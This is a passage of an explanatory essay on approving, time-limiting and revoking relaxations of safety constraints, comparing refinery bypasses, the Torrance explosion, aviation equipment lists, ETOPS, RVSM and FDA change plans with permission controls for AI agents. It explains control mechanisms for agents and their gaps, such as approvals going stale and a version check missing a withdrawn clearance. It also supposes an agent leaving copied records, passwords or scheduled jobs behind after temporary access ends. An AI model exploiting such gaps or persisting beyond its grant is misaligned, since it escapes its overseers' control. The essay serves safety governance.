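Clause 16.2.4, which Schneider Electric quotes in a product manual, lets a plant keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Operators must also know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and how long it may last. The consultancy Kenexis explains that clauses 11.8.4 to 11.8.6 also call for a time limit and compensating measures.

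The trade site Instrumentation Tools describes good practice as approving each bypass before it begins, displaying and tracking all active bypasses, and auditing how staff use them. Tracking matters because two bypasses that are safe on their own may be dangerous together. For example, one team might disable a high-pressure shutdown while another isolates the relief valve that backs it up.

The same can happen to an AI agent. One engineer turns off a filter to investigate a bug, and another removes a required human confirmation to clear a backlog. Each assumes that the other protection is working. Approvers would see the conflict if they checked a single list of every active relaxation before adding a new one.

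### What an airliner may fly without

Airliners often fly with something broken. A minimum equipment list states which items may be out of order, for how long and under what conditions. The FAA publishes a master list for each type of aircraft. Each airline writes its own version, which needs FAA approval and can't be looser than the master list. Anything that affects airworthiness and isn't on the airline's list must work before takeoff.

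| Repair category | Time allowed, not counting the day staff record the fault |
|---|---|
| A | Whatever the list states for that item |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

Many items also require extra procedures. If a thrust reverser, which helps slow the aircraft after landing, is broken, mechanics may have to lock it closed and the crew may have to use calculations that don't rely on it. The list can't cover every combination of faults, so the airline must consider how they interact, and the captain can still refuse the aircraft.

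The list's main advantage is that engineers decide what is acceptable before passengers are waiting at the gate. An AI company could write a similar list for its agent's safeguards. For instance, if the filter that blocks card numbers crashes, the agent might keep answering order questions for up to a day, using only prewritten replies. If the service that enforces the refund limit crashes, the agent would have to stop giving refunds immediately.

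### Waivers and renewals

A minimum equipment list covers foreseeable faults. The FAA can grant waivers for other departures from its rules. For example, someone who wants to fly a small drone outside certain standard limits can apply for a waiver under section 107.200 of the FAA's regulations. The applicant must describe the operation and show that it can be done safely under the waiver's terms, and the FAA can add further limits. The FAA safety manual has separate guidance on risk reviews for approving and renewing air traffic control waivers.

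Renewals are risky because an uneventful record looks like proof of safety. Suppose the holder of a waiver expects one accident in 100 years, but the true rate is one in 10 years. The chance of two years without an accident is *e*^(−0.02), or 98%, at the expected rate and *e*^(−0.2), or 82%, at the true rate. Because a clean record is likely at both rates, it barely helps to distinguish them. Whoever renews the waiver learns more by checking whether the conditions behind the original approval still hold.

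### The Torrance explosion

The refinery in Torrance, California, then owned by ExxonMobil, made gasoline by breaking up heavy oil with a hot catalyst powder. The powder circulated between a reactor containing oil vapor and a regenerator supplied with air. Exhaust gas from the regenerator passed through a turbine called the expander, then through an electrostatic precipitator, which removed dust with charged plates that produced sparks. If oil vapor mixed with air in the precipitator, the sparks could cause an explosion.

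In standby mode, which the company called Safe Park, the unit relied on two barriers to keep the vapor away from the air. The first was a plug of catalyst, which was supposed to pile up on a closed slide valve below the reactor. The second was steam, which was supposed to keep the reactor at a higher pressure than the main column, a vessel that still held oil, so that vapor could not flow back into the reactor.

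In 2012 a power failure put the unit on standby, and the expander would not restart. Refinery rules normally required workers to block the pipes with solid metal plates before anyone entered such equipment. Fitting a plate at the inlet meant removing a section of pipe, which ExxonMobil considered more dangerous than relying on a closed valve. Its engineers therefore wrote a variance, which is a management-approved departure from the rules.

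The engineers had discussed the need for both barriers, but the variance required only a closed slide valve and at least 2,000 pounds of steam an hour to keep the vapor out. It didn't mention the catalyst plug, and nobody had calculated whether that much steam was enough. The job went ahead without an accident.

On 16 February 2015, vibration in the expander put the unit on standby again, and four attempts to restart the expander failed. The next day a group of managers and maintenance staff decided to reuse the 2012 variance. According to the CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017), one manager took the variance to five others individually for approval. They did not meet formally to discuss whether it was still valid, and none of them considered whether the unit was in the same condition as before.

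| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Slide valve | Closed | Closed |
| Catalyst plug above the valve | Present | Absent |
| Steam flow up the reactor's inlet pipe | About 7,000 pounds an hour | About 7,500 pounds an hour |
| Pressure in the main column, above atmospheric | About 4 psi | 9 to 10 psi |

The valve position and steam flow met the variance's requirements in both years. The plug and the column pressure differed between the two years, but the variance set no requirements for them.

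The plug was missing because catalyst had worn away about 16 square inches of the valve over six years. ExxonMobil's documents assumed four to five years between overhauls. Staff had tested the valve by partly closing it, which showed that it could move but not that it could seal. The column pressure was higher because a heat exchanger, due for inspection in 2013, was leaking light oil. In 2012 engineers had used a pressure reading to confirm that the plug was there, but managers did not monitor that reading in 2015.

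On the morning of 18 February, workers came to fit a metal plate at the expander's outlet, where others had already opened a joint in the pipe. Steam was escaping from the joint, so they couldn't safely reach it. The steam had come through the worn valve, which the managers knew was leaking. One wrote in meeting notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?", but they continued anyway. Opening the joint also broke a separate refinery rule about which valves workers could rely on, and nobody had written a variance for that.

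To let the workers reach the joint, a supervisor had the steam flow up the inlet pipe reduced from about 20,000 to 7,500 pounds an hour, which was still far above the variance's minimum. One operator told investigators about asking whether the minimum should be much higher and being told that the engineers had looked at it.

The reactor pressure fell below the column pressure, and oil vapor flowed back through the reactor and the leaking valve. At 8:07 a supervisor's gas alarm sounded, but work continued. At about 8:40 several more alarms sounded, and operators began evacuating the unit and increased the steam. By then the vapor was past the valve, and at 8:48 it exploded in the precipitator.

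Four contract workers sought first aid for injuries suffered while fleeing. A large piece of debris hit scaffolding around two tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. Occupational Health and Safety's *CSB's Top Torrance Recommendation Concerns Variances* (2017) reports that California's workplace safety agency imposed $566,600 in penalties.

The CSB concluded that a company should use MOC for every variance from a procedure. Before reusing a saved variance, the company should check that the conditions, activities and technical assumptions behind the first approval still hold. The CSB also recommended that each variance be reviewed, before managers see it, at a meeting of its author, a process engineer or similar expert, an experienced operator and a safety representative. If they can't agree that the job is safe, a more senior manager should decide.

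ExxonMobil changed its rules to require such teams, a review by discussion, and approval by the production manager. The CSB closed the recommendation as acceptably completed in January 2021, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021).

A meeting might well have prevented the explosion. An operator doubted the steam figure, and engineers had known in 2012 that the plug was necessary. Asking five managers one at a time didn't bring this information together, and each manager may have assumed that another had checked. But the recommendation doesn't set an expiry date for variances. If the 2012 variance had expired when the job ended, staff would have needed a new one in 2015. They could still have copied the old text, so an expiry date works best with a written list of conditions to recheck.

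### Temporary permissions for an AI agent

An extra permission for an AI agent should state its purpose, when it ends and what conditions it assumes. Suppose a courier strike delays thousands of parcels and the company raises the refund agent's limit for the weekend. The record might look like this:

| Part of the permission | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Refunds for parcels delayed by the courier strike |
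| Extra action allowed | Refunds above $50 and up to $100 without confirmation |
| Expiry | Sunday at midnight, or after $20,000 in such refunds |
| Assumed conditions | Same model and tools; parcel tracking works; fraud team on duty |
| Afterwards | The limit returns to $50 |

Stating a permission's purpose prevents people from using it for something else. At Torrance, managers treated a variance for entering the expander as if it also covered opening the outlet joint. Here, the payment service could check that each larger refund is for a delayed parcel.

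The limit should return to $50 automatically. If someone has to remember to lower it on Sunday night, the higher limit may last for months. A line in the agent's instructions, such as "until Sunday, you may refund up to $100", is also weak because it relies on the model to track the date correctly and follow the instruction. The payment service should enforce the expiry and apply the $50 limit whenever it can't confirm that the higher one is still in force.

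Restoring the old setting doesn't undo everything the agent did in the meantime. With temporary access to a customer database, an agent might copy records to another folder, create a password for a second program or schedule a job for next week. All of these could remain after the access ends. The approver should ask what the agent could leave behind, and someone should check for it afterwards.

Extending the permission should require a new approval, with a fresh check of every condition. If the company keeps extending it, the managers probably want a permanent change and should submit one for full review.

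### Approvals that expire when conditions change

An expiry date doesn't help if conditions change before it arrives. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes linking an agent's permissions to the evidence that justified them, and distinguishes between valid and applicable evidence. In the Torrance variance, for example, the evidence from the 2012 job was valid because the job had gone safely, but it didn't apply to a unit without a catalyst plug.

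The system works in five steps:

1. It keeps only the evidence that is both valid and applicable. If *X*ₜ is the state of the agent and its surroundings at time *t*, evidence *e* counts only if Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ) are both true.
2. It works out which claims that evidence supports, such as "this agent can trade safely without supervision".
3. It applies the company's policy to those claims to decide what the agent may do now. The result can never exceed a ceiling set by whoever the agent works for.
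4. If the agent's permissions have changed, it increases a version number, called the authority epoch, by one.
5. Just before an action takes effect, it compares the version number on the action's approval with the current one. If they differ, it rejects the action, which then needs a new approval.

In Shajari's main example, an agent gets approval for a trade under version 41, and the order goes into a queue. Before a program submits the order, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the version becomes 42. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved would still make the trade. With the version check, the order fails even though nobody has edited the policy or revoked the approval, and the agent must ask again under the new limit.

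Shajari tested a prototype in one simulated domain, stock trading. When the market moved into conditions that the agent's evaluation hadn't covered, the system cut the agent's maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and removed its permission to trade live. It restored both when normal conditions returned. Changing a dashboard's color theme did not affect the agent's permissions. In another test, an order was approved under version 1, but the version changed to 2 and the system rejected the order before it reached the simulated broker.

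These tests show that the mechanism works as designed in a controlled setting. They didn't include the queue from the example or a real broker. With an outside broker, conditions could still change after the final check but before the broker accepts the order. Preventing this requires the broker's cooperation or some other way to make the check and the trade a single step.

Checking a version number also doesn't catch every outdated approval. Suppose an agent may place orders up to $10,000, and a compliance officer clears an $8,000 order and then withdraws the clearance. The agent's general permissions haven't changed, so the version number stays the same. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't include it.

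An automatic check can detect a change in a listed condition much faster than a person can, but people still have to identify the right conditions to list, and that is the main difficulty. An automatic check of the Torrance variance would have found the valve closed and the steam above the minimum, and allowed the job to continue.

### When waiting is also dangerous

Sometimes following the normal procedure would cause the harm it is meant to prevent. A pilot facing an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action may break the FAA's flight rules as far as the emergency demands. An airline captain who does so must send a written report within ten days of returning to base. The operators of an American nuclear plant may depart from its license if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would clearly provide it. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure,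 and the plant must notify the NRC within an hour.

Many chemical companies let a manager approve an emergency change by telephone and complete the paperwork afterwards. OSHA's MOC paragraph has no exception for emergencies, so the people on the call still have to address the five considerations it requires before the change, including its effect on safety and how long it will last.

The same approach could work for AI agents. Suppose fraudsters are stealing $5,000 an hour in store credit. An agent can identify suspicious accounts, but a person must confirm each freeze, and a full review of removing that requirement would take six hours. Waiting would cost about $30,000. If the agent could freeze accounts without confirmation and mistakenly froze those of 100 genuine customers, at a cost of $40 each, the company would lose $4,000. It makes sense to approve the change for six hours while the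 review takes place, especially since staff can quickly unfreeze an account. There would be a much weaker case for letting the agent delete accounts, because mistakes would be harder to reverse.

The company should decide in advance who can approve an emergency change, what it may cover and how long it may last. Someone other than the approver should review each change soon afterwards. The agent shouldn't be able to declare an emergency, because a fraudster could deceive it with an invented one. If staff use the emergency route every week, the normal procedure is probably too slow, or they are trying to avoid it.

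The relaxation should also be compared with every alternative, including stopping. At Torrance, managers believed that shutting the unit down completely could be more dangerous than leaving it on standby. That can be true, since shutdowns are unusual operations with their own hazards. But standby also let the refinery restart sooner, and nobody analyzed whether standby was still safe with only the steam barrier left.

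Stopping an AI agent can be dangerous too. If the agent is moving customer records between databases, stopping it halfway may leave some customers in both databases and others in neither. Before the task starts, the company should decide where the agent can safely stop, and test that it can return to that point.

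## Changes approved in advance

An airline's minimum equipment list specifies in advance which faults an aircraft may fly with for a few days. Medical device manufacturers can seek advance approval for permanent changes through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists the changes they expect to make and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application.

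### The problem and the law

Retraining improves software that learns from data, but the manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA for any retraining that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrained its model every three months might have to make four submissions a year, and hospitals would keep using the older version during each review. The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in 2019 to help with this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In December 2022, Congress gave them a legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

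Section 515C isn't limited to AI. Its text in the U.S. Code, *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, sets two conditions for devices that go through the 510(k) process. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get a poor device cleared by promising to fix it later. With the changes, it must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, the older device the FDA compares it with.

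The U.S. Code also limits which version of a device with a plan can serve as a predicate. A new device may be compared only with the version the FDA authorized before any changes were made under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

The FDA explains what a plan for AI software should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the August 2025 version of its guidance. The guidance isn't binding, but the law is. A plan has three parts, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarize:

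1. The description of modifications lists each specific change. It states whether people or software will make the change, whether it will reach every device or only some sites, and how often updates may occur.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks beforehand.
3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others.

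A table should link every planned change to its methods and tests, which makes it easy to spot a change that has no test.

### Retraining a patient monitor

The guidance works through six hypothetical devices. The first is intensive care software that analyzes signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer expects to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, but a model that sounds fewer alarms may also miss more emergencies. The full details of this example are in the FDA's December 2024 version, which has the same three parts and six devices.

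The plan therefore sets two conditions. The false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the device detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the figures blank. If the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points, the manufacturer must show, after allowing for chance, that the new model detects more than 88%. Each update is compared with the original device, so successive updates can't each lose another two points.

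The manufacturer collects new data and keeps the test data away from the developers. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, so that the model can't pass by learning patterns specific to a few hospitals.

If the model fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update. The one exception is that the manufacturer may test again if it investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. A corrupted test file might qualify, but a model that missed too many emergencies would not. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that this exception clarifies the earlier draft.

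If the model passes, the manufacturer releases the update without FDA review, records the change, adds the new performance figures to the labeling and informs users. The manufacturer should already have disclosed in the labeling that the device uses machine learning and has a plan, so users know its behavior may change.

In a variation on the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would like to advertise this, but the plan contains no test for predictions, so the manufacturer needs to make a new submission. Developers of AI agents face the same situation when a new model can do something nobody planned for. The new ability may be welcome, but the approved tests don't cover its safety.

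### A real update

Fibresolve is software that analyzes chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker, IMVARIA, developed version 2 under a plan that the FDA had authorized with version 1. Version 2 adds a second model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity measurement is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

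The plan required version 2 to meet the minimum performance set for the original device and to be at most 10 percentage points worse than version 1. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, ran both versions on the same 300 patients (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, 2026).

| | Minimum | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the software identified | More than 30% | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
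| Patients without it whom the software correctly ruled out | More than 80% | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed. The differences are small enough to be chance, so the test is good evidence that the update did no serious harm and weak evidence that it helped. The margin was generous enough that, with this many patients, version 2 would probably have passed even if it had identified about four fewer people with the disease than version 1 did. Whoever approves a plan should work out the worst result that would pass, because approving the plan means accepting that result.

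Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison direct. But if a manufacturer keeps reusing the test set, its developers gradually learn what it contains, and later versions may work better for those patients than for new ones. The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will prevent this.

### Changes that don't qualify

A plan can't change a device's intended use, and usually can't change its indications (the conditions and patients it is for). An FDA official said at a meeting covered by RAPS that the agency had authorized a handful of exceptions, such as adding a compatible device or a human genetic variant. A plan also shouldn't include changes too small to need a submission, since the manufacturer can already make them.

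In the FDA's example of software that examines skin lesions, the pre-approved plan lets the manufacturer add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, provided the software performs as well on them. The plan doesn't cover heat-sensing cameras, which produce a different kind of image. It also doesn't cover a version for patients to use by themselves, which would bring risks that nobody had considered for a tool meant for doctors.

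A listed change can also fail to qualify because of how the manufacturer made it. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to test it against a different standard for correct answers. The company needs a new submission because the FDA approved the change only in combination with the original test.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new submission before it releases the change. If it releases the change without one, the FDA generally considers the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to ship between states. The agency may then seize the device or seek a court order. Revising the plan usually requires a new submission too; otherwise, a company whose update had failed its tests could lower the pass mark.

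### How many plans exist

Few manufacturers use plans so far, but use is growing. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of records through April 2026, counted 170 devices of all kinds with plans, including 34 AI devices for radiology. The FDA cleared 22 of those 34 in 2025 alone.

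Dabek and colleagues also checked what manufacturers had disclosed. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, manufacturers disclosed a list of changes for 90% of the plans, but disclosed how they would notify users for only 74% and an impact assessment for only 72%. Where they did disclose the notification method, 70% of the plans relied on changes to the labeling or instructions, which a busy clinician may never reread, and 30% on direct correspondence.

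The gap was larger in the radiology review, where none of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of the device's performance or how far performance had to fall before the company would retrain the model. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's database and the device's own summary disagreed, and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand. The FDA sees the full plans, so these details may exist without being public, but hospitals can't check a device's performance against an unpublished retraining threshold.

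Dabek and colleagues call the low use a missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified. The law firm Ropes & Gray had suggested some in its analysis of the December 2024 guidance: a plan takes substantial work at the start, it was unclear how many changes the FDA would accept, and the work might not make updates any faster. Low use limits the evidence on whether plans are safe, though it doesn't show that they are unsafe. Both studies relied on counts of plans and on summaries, and neither measured whether updates made under a plan had good results for patients.

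### Europe, Canada and Britain

The EU AI Act has a similar exception. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that keeps learning after it goes on sale does not need a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this record must be. A provider might list exact changes with pass marks, or write a paragraph about periodic retraining and argue that this is enough. The FDA reviews every plan, but for many high-risk systems outside medicine, such as hiring software, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Advance approval is a much weaker check when a company gives it to itself and no level of detail is required.

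Regulators in Canada and the UK are closer to the American approach. In 2023 Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency joined the FDA in publishing five guiding principles for plans. Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* describes the principles as a foundation for harmonizing the rules. Under them, planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable, among other things. The principles don't make one regulator's authorization valid in another country.

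### A plan for an agent's constraints

A company could write the same kind of plan for constraints it changes often. Suppose the refund agent may refund a lost parcel without confirmation, up to $50, only if the parcel traveled with a courier on an approved list. The company regularly signs contracts with new couriers. Adding one to the list is a relaxation, so each addition would normally need a review. The head of operations could instead approve one plan for all of them:

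| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Add a courier that updates its tracking hourly and photographs every delivery; at most five additions |
| What stays the same | The $50 limit, the model, the tools and every other constraint |
| Test | The agent decides at least 490 of 500 past claims correctly and refuses all of 100 staged false claims |
| If the test fails | The courier stays off the list, and staff record the failure |
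| Expected effect | Up to $300 a month in extra losses per courier, or $1,500 for all five |
| Who is told | Support staff and the fraud team, before the change takes effect |
| End of the plan | After one year, or as soon as the model or a tool changes |

A new courier that meets the specification fits the plan. A program can confirm that the edit changes only the courier list, that fewer than five additions came before it, and that the agent passed. The update could go live the same day.

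Suppose a manager wants the agent to accept a customer's photo of an empty doorstep as proof that a parcel never came. The limit is still $50 and the purpose still to refund lost parcels, but nobody has tested whether the agent can recognize a misleading photo. Like the heat-sensing camera, the photo is a new kind of input, so the change needs a full review.

Every model upgrade needs a full review, so the plan ends when the model changes. The medical rules are similar on this point. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan doesn't permit unrestricted replacement of the model. IMVARIA could add a second model to Fibresolve only because its plan allowed for that kind of change and specified the tests for it.

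Plans will work better for constraints with definite entries, such as a list of couriers, than for instructions like "be more flexible with upset customers", which could mean almost anything. The FDA has the same difficulty with devices built on generative AI. In *FDA Perspective*, a presentation on mental-health devices, Guerrieri (2025) asks how specific the planned changes can be with this technology, and what limits automatic updates would need. For now, a company should probably keep advance approval to permission settings, lists and numerical limits, and leave rewritten instructions and retrained rules to full review.

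### How broad a plan can be

A plan that covers more changes saves more time, but it also permits more versions of an agent that nobody has reviewed. If a company may make ten changes in any combination, it can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and no reviewer will check them all for dangerous combinations.

Defenders of plans reply that narrow bounds and fixed tests prevent this. *FDA PCCP*, Espinosa's guide for manufacturers, contrasts "periodic model retraining", which sets no bounds, with an entry that names the five clinics supplying the images, the type of model, the type of scan and a minimum of 5,000 confirmed labels. A reviewer can picture what the second entry would produce. Espinosa also recommends a limit on total change, so that a series of permitted updates can't turn the device into something the FDA never reviewed.

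If a program enforces the constraints and every change in the plan is a relaxation, the reviewers can examine only the version with all the changes in place, instead of all 1,024 versions, because it allows every action that any other version allows. With the courier plan, they would assume that all five couriers are already on the list and ask whether they would accept that. This covers what the agent is allowed to do, but doesn't fully cover what it will choose to do, since a model may behave differently when its instructions or tools change.

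Fixed tests can go out of date, because fraudsters will invent claims that are not among the 100 staged ones. A company that keeps trying may also get an unsafe update through by luck. If the update has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require new test cases after a failure.

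The reply is convincing for a plan like the courier list, where the reviewers can examine the most permissive version and the tests resemble the real task. It fails for a plan that promises general improvements, because the reviewers would be approving a test without knowing which changes it will be used to judge. But narrow plans speed up only routine updates. A company that wants to raise the $50 limit itself, with little evidence of how the agent handles larger refunds, needs another method.

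## Relaxing a limit in steps as evidence accumulates

A company can also raise a limit a little at a time and use the results of each step to decide on the next. Aviation has loosened two major safety limits this way, one on how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport and one on how close together aircraft may fly at high altitude.

### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails, the crew must reach an airport on the other engine. In 1953, American rules limited these flights to within 60 minutes' flying time of an adequate airport, measured in still air at the speed the airplane can hold on one engine, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). Flights beyond that limit need an approval known as ETOPS, for "extended operations". The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007)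 describes how the agency extended the limit in steps as jet engines became more reliable.

| Year | Longest approved time from an airport | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 minutes | Caribbean only |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | Up to 15% more in some cases |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | Normally after a year at 120 |
| 2000 | 207 minutes | North Pacific, when a 180-minute route isn't possible |
| 2007 | 240 minutes or more | Certain remote areas |

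The main measure is the in-flight shutdown rate, the number of engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours of engine operation. Before the FAA judges a combination of airplane and engine on its record, the world fleet should normally have run for 250,000 engine-hours. The rate must be about 0.05 or lower for 120 minutes and 0.02 or lower for 180. The airline also normally needs 12 months of experience with that airplane and engine before flying at 120 minutes, and another 12 months at 120 before moving to 180.

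A rough calculation shows why the required shutdown rate falls as the allowed diversion time rises. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that the second engine fails during a two-hour diversion is 2 × 0.00005, or 1 in 10,000. At 0.02, the chance during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or about 1 in 17,000. The longer diversion is therefore slightly safer at the lower rate.

If two engines each fail at the higher rate, one of them fails about once in 10,000 flight hours. Even if this always happens two hours from an airport, the other engine has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing before the plane lands. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a double failure about once in 100 million hours. That matches the target in the FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), a probability of at most 10⁻⁸ per hour of losing thrust on both engines from independent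 causes. Double failures would be too rare for anyone to check this target by waiting for them. The FAA could count single failures, but multiplying their probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent.

The FAA also studies why engines shut down. If an airplane is approved for 120 minutes with a shutdown rate above 0.02, its manufacturer has to show that specific repairs and design changes will bring the rate down to 0.02. This process helped improve the engines as well as measure them. Before 1985 the FAA thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower.

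The FAA did not always require airlines and manufacturers to go through the steps. For the Boeing 777, it introduced a way to gain approval without service experience if the manufacturer showed that it had removed the design flaws of earlier airplanes and passed demanding ground and flight tests. Airlines got a similar route, and by 2008 the FAA had granted most of the later approvals through it. The staged route therefore established what a reliable operation needs, and later applicants could show directly that they met those needs. An AI company would find this harder to copy, since it often can't explain a model's failures as precisely as an engineer can explain a cracked blade.

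### Taking an approval back

Airlines feared that the FAA would withdraw an approval as soon as their shutdown rate passed the limit. The FAA averages the rate over 12 months, and a single shutdown has a large effect on a small fleet's average. A hundred twin-engine airplanes flying ten hours a day accumulate 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns and stay below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. Ten such airplanes accumulate 73,000 engine-hours, so one shutdown puts them at 0.014 for a year.

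The FAA therefore promised not to revoke an approval solely because of a high rate. The airline must investigate, and if the FAA finds a common cause or a systemic problem in the airline's program, it may shorten the permitted time or revoke the approval. This protects airlines whose high rate is due to chance, but an airline with a real problem can also argue that its rate is due to chance.

The FAA can act much faster when it knows the cause. In April 2018 it cut the limit for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 to 140 minutes, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains that some compressor blades vibrated at high thrust under certain conditions, which could crack them. After one engine failed, the crew would normally increase thrust on the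 other and might keep it high for the whole diversion, so the first failure made a second more likely.

The FAA gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals, at an estimated cost of $85 per airplane, and accepted public comments only afterwards. A company that relaxes an AI agent's constraints should make restoring them as quick and cheap as that manual change, or managers will hesitate to do it while the evidence is still unclear.

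### Halving the vertical separation

Controllers used to keep aircraft above 29,000 feet at least 2,000 feet apart vertically. The reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM) cut this to 1,000 feet for approved aircraft between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, which created six new flight levels. It began over the North Atlantic in 1997 and then spread to the North Pacific, according to Aviation Today (2002). Europe followed on 24 January 2002.

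Aircraft over the oceans mostly follow parallel routes, whereas European traffic crosses, climbs and descends in crowded airspace. A good record over the Atlantic was therefore only limited evidence of safety in Europe. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, prepared a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the change would be safe enough. Kelly reported for FlightGlobal that Eurocontrol saw three major risks to the decision on whether to go ahead, one of which was not finishing the safety case in time.

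The case used targets from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The total risk from vertical collisions must not exceed 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in 200 million hours. The part caused by technical errors in keeping height must not exceed half that limit.

Izquierdo (2004), in *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004*, describes how Eurocontrol estimated the risk. The model multiplies two numbers: how often aircraft on neighboring levels pass directly over each other, and the probability that two aircraft assigned to different levels are really at the same height. For technical errors in level flight, the result was

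0.00809 per hour × 3.62 × 10⁻⁹ = 2.93 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour,

about 85 times below the technical target.

Both numbers rely on extrapolation. An average aircraft is about 0.02 nautical miles across, so overlaps are too rare to count. Eurocontrol instead counted aircraft passing within half a nautical mile of each other and calculated how many would have overlapped. It measured heights from ground stations, because an altimeter with an error can show the crew the correct level while the aircraft flies at another. It then fitted curves to the measured errors to estimate the chance of a much larger one. The estimated technical risk was almost four times lower than the year before, mainly because more data had changed the ends of these curves.

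Mistakes by pilots and controllers are a larger risk than technical errors and are harder to measure. Eurocontrol collected 51 reports of height deviations over four months in 2004 and used 29 of them, including nine deviations of 1,000 feet or more. It estimated the total risk at between 0.81 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.97 × 10⁻⁹. Both figures were below the target, but the higher one was more than three times the 2003 estimate. Technical errors accounted for at most 4% of the total risk.

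The range depended partly on how Eurocontrol treated regions that reported no deviations. Counting their flight hours lowers the estimate, whether their controllers made no mistakes or didn't report them. Izquierdo concluded that RVSM could be considered "tolerably safe", but that the data were not good enough to confirm with appropriate confidence that it met the overall target. An AI company faces the same problem if its evidence consists of incident reports, since a team that reports nothing will appear to have the safest agent.

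After meeting Eurocontrol's managers in November 2002, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin argued in *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case* that their original case was flawed because they had not calculated the combined risk of all the kinds of encounter they had identified. The case also omitted chain reactions, in which an automatic warning makes one aircraft avoid another and come too close to a third. Eurocontrol had simulated the new separation using a few days of rearranged radar data. Ladkin estimated that supporting the target statistically would take data from 10 to 20 years of European flights.

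This criticism shows that the target wasn't confirmed by counting, but it doesn't show that RVSM was unsafe. The safety case depends on the collision model and on continued checks of its inputs. The model has also produced unfavorable results. Moek and Smeltink (2005) found that Africa would need significant measures to bring its estimated risk below the target, and in 2008 the region was still preparing its case for introducing RVSM. ICAO's *AFI RVSM PISC Core Document* (2008) adds that meeting the numerical target would not by itself show that RVSM was safe there.

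Regional agencies still repeat the calculation. For an area covering Australia and some of its neighbors, the Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) gives a total risk of 0.92 × 10⁻⁹ for 2024. Almost a third of the risk from human and operational errors came from six failures to coordinate when one control center handed an aircraft to another.

### What a clean record proves

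Suppose an AI agent completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

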